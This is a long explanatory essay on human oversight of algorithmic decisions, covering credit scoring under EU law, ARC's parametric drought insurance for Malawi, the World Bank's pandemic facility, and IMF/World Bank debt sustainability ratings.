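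The reviewer also needs information that the algorithm did not use. The best bail judges considered defendants' mental health and finances, and the hotline staff had heard the allegation itself. An explanation of the score is a poor substitute because it directs attention back to information the algorithm already used. Green reports that people do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. This takes longer but gives new staff practice in judging cases themselves. Hotline staff who started after the score was introduced might follow its mistakes more often than colleagues who had learned to work without it.

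People should be able to overrule an algorithm as easily in one direction as in the other. Australia's aged-care assessors have no authority to overrule theirs at all. In Allegheny County, staff needed permission to leave a high-scoring family alone but not to investigate a low-scoring one, which may be partly why they resisted low scores more successfully than high ones.

But people with the authority to correct mistakes can also use it to change the policy. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, consider an employment service whose algorithm recommends who should get training. Suppose ministers want to favour people with care duties, but advisers prefer whoever is most likely to find a job. If advisers can override the algorithm without limit, ministers have no control over which values the service follows.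 Even if advisers may change only a small share of recommendations, they can affect the result enough that ministers should have picked a different algorithm. An agency should therefore tell overseers what the policy is for, and whether they may depart from it or only correct how the algorithm applied it.

Officials will not use their authority if doing so is too risky for them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. One likely reason is that a judge who follows a recommendation can point to it if the defendant commits a crime. Public pressure can instead push judges towards detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to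 follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct had barely changed.

An agency can protect officials who disagree with an algorithm and still discipline those who fail to read the file. It should not set a target for overrides. British and European data-protection guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, but officials who override results to look independent will change correct results to wrong ones. A better method is to mix test files with known answers into the ordinary work, measure *c* and *f*, and publish both. Where no right answer exists, as with the ceiling on care hours, the agency could instead publish officials' reasons for departing from the algorithm, and the minister would have to say whether the policy should change.

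## Credit scores and bank lending

Unlike most public agencies, a bank learns whether many of its decisions were right, because it finds out which borrowers repay. Lenders and legislators still make several choices before and after predicting repayment, though this feedback can make consumer credit look like prediction alone.

### From repayment records to a score

A credit score is a number that expresses how likely someone is to repay a loan. To build one, a bank or credit agency takes several years of old loans and marks each as repaid or defaulted. It then looks for facts known when the borrower applied, such as earlier missed payments and existing debts, that distinguish the two groups. The method assumes that a new applicant will behave like earlier borrowers with similar characteristics.

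Many lenders use logistic regression, as Cnaf does for its fraud score, and convert the resulting odds into points. Suppose 500 points on one scale means that 10 people repay for each one who defaults, and every extra 50 points doubles this ratio. A woman with 550 points belongs to a group in which 20 people repay for each one who defaults, so her chance of default is 1 in 21, or about 4.8 percent.

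Somebody has to define default before a model can predict it. Under EU capital rules, a borrower is in default if they are more than 90 days late on any material debt, or if the bank considers them unlikely to pay. The second test relies on human judgement, so the European Central Bank, which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, expects them to check that different employees apply it in the same way (ECB, 2026). A model trained to predict default therefore learns partly from employees' judgements about who was unlikely to pay.

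Legislators also restrict which facts a score may use. German law forbids scores that use only a person's address. It lets agencies count an unpaid bill only in certain circumstances, for example if a court has confirmed the debt or the debtor has acknowledged it. A disputed bill might well help predict default, but counting it would let any company damage a customer's score by sending a false invoice.

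### From a score to a yes, a no or a price

In an invented example, a bank lends €1,000 for a year. It earns a margin *m* of €80 after its costs if the borrower repays, and loses an amount *L* of €600 if the borrower defaults. By the same calculation as for the earlier loan of 100, the bank breaks even when the chance of default is

*p* = *m* / (*m* + *L*) = 80/680, or about 11.8 percent.

The bank therefore needs at least 7.5 borrowers to repay for each one who defaults, which corresponds to a score of about 480.

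| Score | Chance of default | Expected profit at a margin of €80 | Margin needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 16.7% | −€33 | €120 |
| 500 | 9.1% | €18 | €60 |
| 550 | 4.8% | €48 | €30 |
| 600 | 2.4% | €63 | €15 |

Only the chance of default is a prediction about the borrower. If the bank charges everyone the same margin, its reliable customers help to pay for the others' defaults. If it sets a price for each level of risk, it can lend to a borrower with a score of 450, but it must charge him at least eight times the margin that would cover the risk of lending to someone with a score of 600. The higher price may also make him more likely to default.

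Suppose parliament then caps interest rates, so that the margin cannot exceed €100. A bank that wants to break even will refuse the man with 450 points, although his score has not changed. The cap protects borrowers from high interest rates, but some of them can no longer get a loan. Whether the protection justifies the refusals is a political judgement, as is the choice of threshold for fraud scores.

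### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

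In its first case on Article 22, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered whether the rule applies to a credit agency that only supplies a score. The case is known as the SCHUFA ruling, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

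The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. The CJEU held that where a lender draws strongly on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the agency would have had no duty to give OQ an explanation, because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have given a full one, because it would not have known how the agency had calculated the score.

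The same problem arose in Arkansas, where two public bodies each referred the matter to the other. For credit scores, the CJEU addressed it by making the credit agency answerable for its part, regardless of who signs the refusal. The court also looked beyond the formal arrangement, in which the score only informed the bank.

The same score can therefore be an automated decision at one bank and a piece of information at another. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the CJEU left the German court to establish whether the score had been decisive in OQ's case and whether an exception applied. A bank could try to avoid Article 22 by having its staff depart from scores more often, whether or not that improved its decisions.

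### What the applicant must be told

The CJEU said more about explanations in a case from Austria. A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting her credit was very good. It said only that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting".

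In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more, yet the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court, where an expert proposed that she receive the formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and a list of other people's scores for comparison.

The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports that CK was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. The judgment, available on BAILII, requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form she can understand, however complex the system is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough.

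The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result. For instance, a company could say that she would have got the contract if she had lived at the same address for three years instead of one. *Beyond transparency* criticises this kind of explanation, with some reason. CK learns from it how to satisfy the model, but not whether a recent move is a good reason to refuse someone a phone contract. Still, if the company has recorded the wrong address, she could see that the error mattered.

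Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they cannot decide for themselves what to withhold. They must show the material to a court or the data-protection authority, which weighs secrecy against the applicant's rights and has the final say. But in a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year, more than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the CJEU's judgment.

### New rights for borrowers

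Since 20 November 2026, EU countries have had to apply a new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Article 18 gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data. This right goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR because it applies even if an employee made the final decision. Consumers can obtain a clear explanation, give their view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects someone must tell them if it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

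The directive also bars lenders from using data from social networks or data about health, religion or ethnic origin, and from basing the assessment on credit history alone. The last rule matters to people who have never borrowed, although a lender that considers their income may still refuse them.

Under the directive, lenders may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed. A lender that earned €800 on a repaid €1,000 loan and lost €600 on a default would break even at a 57 percent chance of default, so it could profit from lending to people who would probably default. The directive forbids such loans even if the borrower wants one. But it gives no figure for "likely", so national authorities and courts may have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

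The rules now cover many small purchases. Demokraatti's *Velaksi ostaminen muuttui nyt* (2026) reports that lenders in Finland must normally check whether people can pay even when the credit carries no interest or fees, as in many "buy now, pay later" offers. In *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), the Austrian retailers' association Handelsverband welcomed the protection against excessive debt but warned of bureaucracy and less freedom in how people pay. Shops cannot have an employee assess every customer who pays in instalments, so the directive will probably increase the number of automated assessments, while giving each customer the right to ask for a human review afterwards.

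The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will add requirements for the systems themselves. It classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when its purpose is to detect financial fraud. The requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law in force since July has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act lets banks avoid some requirements that overlap with existing banking rules, but not human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise* (2025).

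### Why bank capital rules require human judgement

Banking law required human judgement long before the AI Act, for a different reason. A bank must fund part of its lending with its own capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. With permission, a bank may use its own ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital it needs. If those ratings are too optimistic, the bank will hold too little capital.

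Article 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation (*Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2013) sets the conditions for rating models. The models must predict well and use representative data, and the bank must regularly test their results against actual outcomes. The bank must also complement the models with human judgement that considers relevant information they leave out. For example, if a town's main employer announces that it will close, a model trained on last year's records will keep rating the workers as safe borrowers until someone intervenes.

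Under a 2024 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, banks that calculate capital from their own ratings "shall" use models. Article 174 previously applied only "if" a bank used them. The requirement for human judgement did not change, so these banks need both. Legislators also set minimum default risks that override the models' estimates. For capital purposes, a bank must assume a default risk of at least 0.05 percent a year on most household loans and at least 0.1 percent on some revolving credit.

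The European Banking Authority, which writes common rules for EU supervisors, specifies where banks may use human judgement. Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) says staff may assess qualitative factors within the rating model, override its inputs or override its outputs. Staff may also help to design the model, but the bank must justify their contribution and analyse its effect on the model's performance, according to Better Regulation's *Human judgement in estimation of risk parameters* (2017). Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement* explains that if overrides significantly reduce predictive power, the bank must address how staff use them. Supervisors require human judgement but do not presume that it improves the ratings, a position similar to what Green recommends for governments.

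These rules serve a different purpose from the consumer's right to a review. A rating analyst protects the bank's solvency and may never speak to a borrower. The job can properly include moving a whole group of borrowers to a riskier grade. Article 174 does not require anyone to approve each loan.

The two sets of rules overlap in practice because a bank must also use the ratings behind its capital figures when it lends. The ECB notes that the AI Act could affect capital models through this "use test". It also expects banks to avoid unnecessary complexity and to stop continuously learning models from making major changes automatically. The ECB wants this control so that an unnoticed change does not leave a bank with too little capital, while the French constitutional court wanted similar control over self-revising algorithms so that officials could explain their decisions.

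### Whether automation has widened access

Most of the evidence on discrimination comes from the United States, where lenders generally have to report the race and ethnicity of mortgage applicants. An early study by Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) compared an automated system with human underwriters, the employees who assess applications. The system predicted default more accurately and approved more people, especially from groups that lenders had underserved. Freddie Mac, the mortgage company that developed the system, had an interest in this result. In a more recent randomised experiment on car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams found that an algorithm's loans were more profitable than those of human underwriters.

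Automation has also removed some opportunities to discriminate. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell et al., 2024) examines pandemic loans to small businesses, which private lenders issued and the US government guaranteed in full. The lenders chose whom to serve. Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their procedures, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. Because the lenders bore no credit risk, the risk of default could not justify the earlier gap in lending.

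The evidence on loan pricing is less encouraging. Bartlett and colleagues, in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), compared mortgages on which government-backed institutions covered the risk of default. Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest than others who posed the same risk, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. Online lenders had smaller gaps on some kinds of mortgage but similar ones on others. An algorithm that doesn't use race can still produce such gaps if it sets higher rates for people who are less likely to compare offers.

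Better prediction benefits some groups more than others. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster and colleagues applied machine learning to US mortgage records and estimated that Black and Hispanic borrowers would be less likely than others to gain from its use. Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that credit scores predicted default less precisely for disadvantaged groups, mainly because their credit files contained less information. They estimated that equally precise scores would roughly halve the gap in approval rates.

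The invented bank shows why more information can widen or narrow access to loans. Suppose half of a group of recent immigrants have a 5 percent chance of default and half have a 25 percent chance, but their short files look the same. The bank sees an average of 15 percent, above its limit of 11.8 percent, and refuses everyone. With better data, it would lend to the safer half. In another group, half have a 3 percent chance of default and half have a 15 percent chance. The bank sees an average of 9 percent and accepts everyone, but better data would lead it to refuse the riskier half.

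In Europe it is harder to find out which effect dominates, because data-protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin. Without such data, a bank cannot easily tell whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. The law that postponed the AI Act's duties also extended the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, which may make such checks easier.

### Whether private credit involves political judgement

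On one view, lending is ordinary commerce. A bank that refuses a good borrower loses the profit, and the borrower can go to a competitor. The bank cannot order applicants to do anything, so lending falls outside the non-delegable core, which concerns public power. Society may forbid racial discrimination without treating each loan as a political decision, just as it forbids restaurants to discriminate without deciding what they serve. And if an algorithm predicts repayment better than a loan officer, requiring the officer to decide wastes money and excludes people who would have repaid.

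Defenders of a public role reply that people often need credit to buy a home or start a business, and that taxpayers carry some of the risk that banks take for profit, because governments back deposit insurance and have rescued failing banks. The argument from competition is also weak when most lenders rely on the same score, because their decisions are not independent. One mistake in a woman's file can lead ten banks to refuse her.

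The commercial view is more convincing about the typical individual loan. Whether a borrower will repay €1,000 is a question of fact, even if nobody can know the answer in advance. The political choices set the conditions under which banks lend, including interest caps, guarantees, capital requirements and the data that a score may use. Legislators and supervisors make these choices, and voters or courts can hold them to account.

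A reviewer at the bank can correct an address or consider a new job, but cannot change any of those terms. If the man with 450 points asks for a review, the reviewer may confirm that his score is accurate and that the bank would lose money on him at the legal maximum price. There could be a public reason to lend to him, perhaps that he cannot reach the only job in the area without a car. The bank has no duty to take a loss for that reason, but a government could guarantee half of the loss, and his application would then pass.

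## Disaster insurance that pays when a model says so

Some governments have bought disaster insurance that deliberately leaves out the kind of human review that a borrower in the EU can now request after an automated refusal. Under a term called a parametric trigger, the insurer pays when a measured or modelled index passes a set value, whatever the actual loss. Malawi bought such a policy in 2015 and then had a severe drought. The government and its partners found that 6.5 million people needed food aid, while the insurer's model gave an estimate of 20,594 people affected by the drought.

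### Parametric triggers and basis risk

Under ordinary crop insurance, a farmer whose maize fails makes a claim and the insurer sends someone to inspect the field. This takes time, the two sides may disagree about the loss, and a farmer who expects compensation may take more risks. A parametric policy might instead pay $100 if the nearest rain gauge records less than 300 millimetres in a season. The insurer can pay within days because it doesn't need to inspect the field, and the farmer can't make a payout more likely by taking risks.

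The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the payout doesn't match the actual loss. If the gauge records 320 millimetres of rain but most of it falls after the maize has died, the farmer gets nothing. If it records 280 and the farmer has a well, they get $100 without having lost anything. Raising the trigger to 350 millimetres would pay more farmers who had losses, but also more who had none, and everyone's premium would go up.

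Malawi had already experienced basis risk. For four years it bought contracts that would pay if a drought index, averaged over the whole country, passed a threshold. There were droughts, but each time enough rain fell elsewhere to keep the average from passing the threshold, so the contracts never paid, according to *The wrong model for resilience*, a report for the charity ActionAid (Reeves 2017).

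### From rainfall to a payment

African Risk Capacity (ARC) is an African Union agency that helps governments prepare for disasters. Its insurance company belongs to the governments that buy policies and to its British and German funders. Malawi paid it a premium of $4.7 million to cover the 2015–16 growing season. ARC's model, Africa RiskView, calculated whether to pay in five steps:

1. Satellite data provide an estimate of rainfall in each ten-day period.
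2. The model assumes that farmers plant maize once a ten-day period brings 20 millimetres of rain. It then calculates how much of the water the maize needs, up to harvest, the rain has supplied.
3. It compares each district's result with the median of the previous five seasons.
4. Where the season was worse than that, it uses data on how vulnerable the population is to estimate how many people the drought has affected.
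5. It multiplies this number by about $42, the assumed cost of helping one person.

Malawi's policy would pay only if the resulting cost exceeded $58.58 million, which corresponds to about 1.39 million people. Reeves calculates that it would then pay roughly 27 percent of the excess, up to $30 million. For *N* affected people, the payout was therefore about

0.27 × ($42 × *N* − $58.58 million).

| People affected | Modelled cost | Payout |
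|---|---|---|
| 20,594 (first result) | $0.9 million | $0 |
| 1.39 million (threshold) | $58.6 million | $0 |
| About 2.1 million (implied by the eventual payout) | $88.6 million | $8.1 million |
| 4 million | $170 million | $30 million |
| 6.5 million (government's assessment) | $273 million | $30 million |

Even if the model had matched the government's figure exactly, the policy would have paid no more than $30 million, while the government put the cost of its response at $395 million. The threshold and the cap were political choices, because they determined how much of a disaster's cost Malawi would have to cover itself or ask donors to cover. ActionAid found that the villagers it interviewed knew nothing about the policy.

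### The wrong maize

Malawi's president declared a state of emergency in April 2016. In May, the government, UN agencies and charities found severe food shortages in 24 of the country's 28 districts, with the worst in the south. The insurance model estimated that 20,594 people were affected, all in two central districts. This was far below the threshold for a payout, so the policy paid nothing.

ARC investigated and said in a statement (African Risk Capacity, 2016) that the model had performed as expected given its settings, and that the satellite data agreed with rainfall measured on the ground. Researchers from a university in Lilongwe then helped survey households and found the problem. The model assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days to ripen, but many farmers had switched to varieties that take 90. According to ActionAid, these varieties made up about 60 percent of the maize planted.

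Suppose maize needs the same amount of water in every ten-day period and gets enough except during a 30-day dry spell. A 90-day variety gets enough in six periods out of nine, or 67 percent. A 130-day variety gets enough in ten out of 13, or 77 percent, because it is still growing when the rain returns. The model counted affected people only in districts that fell below their recent normal, so a small change like this in the crop results could add the vulnerable population of many districts at once. Correcting the maize variety raised the estimate about a hundredfold, to some 2 million people, and led to a payout of $8.1 million.

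| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | Malawi declares a state of emergency |
| May 2016 | The government counts 6.5 million people in need |
| 14 November 2016 | ARC announces the revised result and the payout |
| January 2017 | Malawi receives the money |

Malawi had planned for the insurance to pay in May in a severe drought, so that food distribution could start by August, but the payment arrived eight months late.

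Malawi and ARC shared responsibility for the mistake. Malawian experts had chosen the model's settings with ARC, whose governing board must approve them before a country can buy a policy. According to Reeves, ARC's interim analysis suggested that they had concentrated on settings that reproduced past droughts. A model can fit the past well and still miss a recent change in what farmers plant. Officials could have known about this change, since the government had been encouraging farmers to plant the faster varieties.

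The corrected figure of 2 million was still less than a third of the government's 6.5 million, though ARC considered it reasonable. ActionAid points out that the model tried to isolate the effect of one season's low rainfall. The government counted everyone who could not get enough food, which could include people who had not recovered from the previous year's floods and drought, or who could not afford maize after its price had risen by more than 60 percent. More accurate data would not fully close the gap, because the two figures measure different things. Someone had to decide which kinds of hunger the insurance would cover, and covering more would have raised the premium.

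### How far the settings could move the result

At ARC's request, the World Bank tested how much the model's results depended on its settings. The testers changed one setting at a time and recalculated Malawi's losses for 1984 to 2016 (Bavandi 2017, *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness*). The length of the maize's growing period, the setting that had been wrong, affected the results most. In years with large losses, the model's average estimate was $78 million, and a plausible change to one setting could move it by as much as $115 million.

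Most of the changes lowered the estimate, so in another drought, correcting the model's assumption about maize might have cancelled a payout instead of releasing one. Malawi would probably not have asked for the correction in that case.

When the testers changed several settings together, about two-thirds of the results for large-loss years were within $50 million of the original. For an estimate of $78 million, that is a range of $28 million to $128 million. Malawi's policy would have paid nothing at the low end and almost $19 million at the high end. These are rough figures from a five-day review, which tested the model's stability, not whether its estimates matched real losses. But they suggest that whether Malawi got any money could easily depend on a technical setting.

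The model could also trigger too large a payout. ARC calculated that the same policy would have paid $15.6 million for the previous season, which left 2.8 million people needing food aid. That is almost twice what Malawi received for the following season, when more than twice as many people went hungry.

### Whether anyone overruled the model

ActionAid and ARC disagree about how the payment came about. A senior Malawian official told Reeves that ARC's staff had refused to review the result, so the government had to make its case to the board. In September 2016 a newspaper quoted the finance minister as saying that the two sides had agreed on $4 million, which suggested to ActionAid that they had bargained. In its reply, ARC denies that it negotiated or paid as a favour. It says it corrected the data, the members of its insurance company unanimously approved the changed policy, and the index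 then triggered the payment.

ARC is probably right that nobody simply picked the $8.1 million figure, since it followed from the formula once the maize input had changed. But the policy Malawi originally bought did not pay, and people had to decide to amend it after the drought. The members who voted included other African governments, which shared the company's capital, and Germany, which had said earlier that month that it did not want a precedent for renegotiating payouts. Changing an input after the drought had the same effect as overriding the output directly.

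This override improved the decision because it relied on a survey of what farmers had planted and brought the estimate closer to what people on the ground had found. The override was slow partly because there was no set procedure for reviewing a payout, as ARC confirmed to ActionAid. Nobody had agreed in advance who could ask for a review, what evidence would count or how long it could take.

### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

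The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after donors had been slow to respond to Ebola in West Africa. It could pay the poorest countries from a cash fund when a committee approved a request. Investors and insurance companies also provided up to $425 million of cover, partly through bonds. If an outbreak met the conditions for this cover, the investors would lose some of their money and the countries would receive it.

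The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for COVID-19:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There had been at least 250 cases in total, and at least 250 deaths in countries that can borrow from the World Bank.
- More than one country had recorded 20 or more deaths.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20 percent of the cases.
- Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially.

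The last condition was first met for the two weeks from 31 March to 13 April 2020. On 27 April the committee divided $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, among 64 countries. All of the money had reached them by the end of September.

Disaster-aid specialists harshly criticised the delay, according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020). If cases double every week, there are about 4,000 times as many after 12 weeks, so waiting that long loses much of the benefit of paying early. In the facility's defence, the World Bank notes that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the insurance triggered, or 0.62 percent of the world's total. This is a fair point, although countries that could test few people would also have reported few cases.

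The insurance also covered Ebola, but only outbreaks that spread across borders. An outbreak that began in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo but very few in neighbouring Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing. The cash fund, where a committee decided whether to pay, gave $11.4 million for an earlier Congolese outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for this one in 2019. It could send money within days of the committee's approval.

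The insurance turned out well financially for the donors, who had paid $107.2 million in premiums, but one payout is too few to judge it by. People also kept some discretion after the trigger. The committee gave each country between $1 million and $15 million, depending on its population and reported cases, with more for countries affected by conflict or weak government. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020 and closed the whole facility in April 2021.

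### Judgement exercised in advance

The economists Clarke and Dercon make the strongest case for automatic payment. They argue that the main problem with disaster aid is that donors and governments decide what help to give only after a disaster, so everyone affected has to plead for it. This gives people in need a reason to exaggerate, and donors who suspect exaggeration a reason to wait. A minister handing out money just before an election may also favour districts that vote for the governing party. Oxfam's *How can we make Disasters Dull?*, a review of their book, explains that automatic triggers are meant to protect the response from political manipulation.

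On this view, people still exercise political judgement when a trigger determines the payout, but they do so earlier, when nobody knows which district the next drought will hit and it is harder to favour anyone. Italy's highest administrative court said something similar about officials who weigh competing interests while their software is being developed. Clarke and Dercon give an example from livestock insurance, in which the split is set in advance so that nobody has to argue about who pays during the crisis. The insurer pays for average losses between 6 and 30 percent of the animals in an area, and the government pays for anything above that. If 40 percent die, the insurer covers 24 percentage points, the government 10 and the herders the remaining 6.

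A rule can be wrong fairly often and still be worth having if early money is much more useful than late money. African Risk Capacity says that an early, planned response is more than four times as cost-effective as one that depends on appeals. A cost-benefit analysis that Clarke wrote with the economist Ruth Hill assumed that delivering $1 through ARC would cost $1.50, and Reeves cites a later estimate of $2. Let *s* be the share of payouts that arrive in a real drought, and suppose the rest are worth nothing. Insurance then does more good than spending the same money on late aid if

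4 × *s* > 1.5, or *s* > 37.5 percent.

At a cost of $2, the share has to be above 50 percent. A trigger that is right only two times in three would pass either test. But the calculation assumes the money comes early. A payout as late as Malawi's is worth no more than other late aid and costs more to deliver.

A government could also respond early using its own savings instead of insurance. Clarke and Hill found that savings were better value than insurance from African Risk Capacity (ARC) for droughts expected more often than about once in six years, which included the once-in-five-year droughts Malawi had insured against. ARC replies that governments with urgent needs cannot leave money unspent for years, and that sharing risk among countries roughly halves the cost of insurance. The first reply is another argument for governments binding themselves in advance, since a minister can spend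 savings on something else but cannot get a premium back.

This argument is weaker if others made most of the decision. Malawian officials told ActionAid that they had advised against the policy. They said the government entered the talks believing the World Bank would pay the premium, and went ahead on the advice of the World Bank and rich countries. None of the officials and experts ActionAid interviewed would have renewed the policy, and they preferred to spend the money on alternatives such as irrigation, social protection or an emergency fund. However, ActionAid interviewed them before ARC revised its decision, when the policy looked like a complete loss.

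### Payouts in southern Africa since 2024

Malawi did not renew its policy for 2016–17 but later bought ARC insurance again, with the African Development Bank helping to pay the premiums. When another severe drought hit southern Africa in 2024, ARC expected to pay $62 million, including $11.6 million to Malawi, $13.3 million to Zambia and $5.5 million to Mozambique, according to ReliefWeb. Zimbabwe was to receive $31.8 million, about 7 percent of the $430 million it had requested in humanitarian aid (Insurance Journal, 2024).

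Payouts have continued on a smaller scale. Malawi received almost $3.4 million in July 2025, according to The Southern African Times' *Malawi Receives US$3.3 Million Insurance Payout from ARC to Address Drought Impacts* (2025), and Musselwhite (2025) reported a $2 million payout to Mozambique that October. The idea is also spreading. In November 2026 the Asian Development Bank and Japan backed a $6 million pilot of parametric drought insurance for Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Naoero (Nauru), according to Willard's *ADB and Japan back $6m Pacific parametric drought insurance pilot* (2026).

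ARC has also tried to pay sooner. In Malawi and Zambia it tested a policy that pays when rain is short early in the season, so that farmers can replant before the harvest fails. Poole, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity*, report that it paid nothing in its first year, 2023–24, although ARC's ordinary policies paid both countries for that season's drought. They warn that unpaid premiums, slow purchasing and missing lists of recipients could all cancel the benefit of an early trigger. *Enabling Early Drought Response Through Anticipatory Insurance*, from the Intra-ACP Disaster Risk Reduction Programme, reports that the early policy paid Malawi $311,000 in 2024–25. ARC's model estimated that drought could affect up to 9 million Malawians that season, so the payout came to about three cents per person.

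### A way to correct the model

ARC responded to the mistake in Malawi by checking its models more carefully before selling policies. Its *Planned Improvements in Quality Assurance and Control to Africa RiskView* (2017) announced a checklist for the most influential settings, routine tests of how much they change the result, and a later start date for policies in southern and eastern Africa to leave more time for checking. ARC also planned to include farmers' groups and universities in the national teams that choose the settings. A committee of outside experts now reviews each country's version of the model and recommends improvements. ARC describes the committee's job as improving the settings, which does not give it the power to correct a payout.

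These checks would probably have caught the wrong assumption about maize, but they cannot catch changes after the policy starts. ActionAid therefore wanted a review process and a reserve fund for droughts that the model clearly misses. The main objection is cost. ARC passed more than half of its drought risk for 2015–16 to commercial reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. Reinsurers can price a fixed rule, but they would charge more or refuse the business if governments could argue for more money after every bad harvest.

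A narrower review might avoid most of this cost. Either side could ask independent surveyors to correct a recorded fact, such as which type of maize farmers had planted, within 30 days of the first result. The correction would apply whether it raised or lowered the payout, and nobody could change the threshold or what the policy covers. Under this rule, Malawi could have had its $8.1 million by about mid-2016. It could not have used the review to claim for people who went hungry because maize had become too expensive. It would have had to negotiate that coverage, and the higher premium for it, before the next season.

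## Lending to states, where judgement may overrule the model

Malawi waited months for its drought payment partly because nobody had agreed in advance how to review the model's result. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, and the World Bank, which lends for development, have built such a review into their joint assessments of whether low-income countries can carry their debts. Their model produces a risk signal, and staff may replace it with a different rating if they give reasons.

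### From forecasts to a risk signal

The IMF and World Bank introduced their debt sustainability framework in 2005 and last revised it in 2017. The IMF's *Review of Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* sets out the version now in force. The framework classifies each country's capacity to carry debt as weak, medium or strong, using a score that combines the World Bank's rating of the country's institutions with economic growth at home and worldwide, foreign currency reserves, and money sent home by citizens abroad. World Bank staff rate the institutions, so even this first step depends partly on human judgement.

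A team from both institutions then forecasts the country's economy and debts for ten years. It compares external debt, which the country owes to foreign creditors, with four thresholds, two for the size of the debt and two for the payments due each year. The team measures the size of the debt at its present value, or what the future payments are worth today, so a low-interest loan counts for less than its face value. At a discount rate of 5 percent, for example, $100 due in 20 years without interest has a present value of about $38.

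The table gives the thresholds in percent, with forecasts for an invented country of medium capacity.

| Indicator | Weak | Medium | Strong | Invented country's highest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External debt to GDP | 30 | 40 | 55 | 36 |
| External debt to exports | 140 | 180 | 240 | 165 |
| Yearly payments to exports | 10 | 15 | 21 | 13 |
| Yearly payments to government revenue | 14 | 18 | 23 | 20 |

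The team also runs stress tests, which repeat the forecast after a shock such as a fall in exports or in the exchange rate. The signal is low risk if the country stays within every threshold, moderate if it crosses one only under stress, and high if it crosses one in the main forecast. A fourth rating, "in debt distress", is for countries that have missed payments or must restructure their debts. A separate signal for overall risk also accounts for the government's domestic debt.

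In most years, the invented country's payments take about 12 percent of government revenue, but a bond that falls due in two instalments raises the figure to 20 percent in both 2029 and 2030. The framework ignores a breach that occurs in only one year, but two years are enough to make the signal high.

Staff could still rate the country's risk as moderate. Cheng, Rosendorff and Shim (2025) explain in *The Geopolitics of Debt Sustainability Analysis* that staff may adjust the rating, particularly when a breach is minor or borderline. Suppose the government has already saved the money for both instalments. The model compares payments with each year's revenue, so it leaves out the savings, much as Meehl's table left out Professor Glotz's broken leg. Staff would have to mention their departure from the model in the summary of their analysis and justify it in the text. A promise to raise taxes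 before 2029 would be a weaker reason, because the government might not keep it.

### What a country can bear

Under the framework, staff must also decide whether a country's debt is sustainable. There is no mechanical signal for this, so they use their judgement, guided by how large and lasting the breaches are. According to the IMF and World Bank's *Review of the Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2026), debt is unsustainable when no "politically and economically feasible" policies offer a reasonable prospect of avoiding a restructuring, in which creditors accept less money or later payment.

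A government could repay a great deal of debt by closing enough schools and clinics. Whether that is feasible depends partly on a prediction of how much hardship citizens would tolerate, and partly on a political judgement about how much anyone may ask of them. In this framework, officials in Washington make that judgement, and the citizens affected cannot vote them out.

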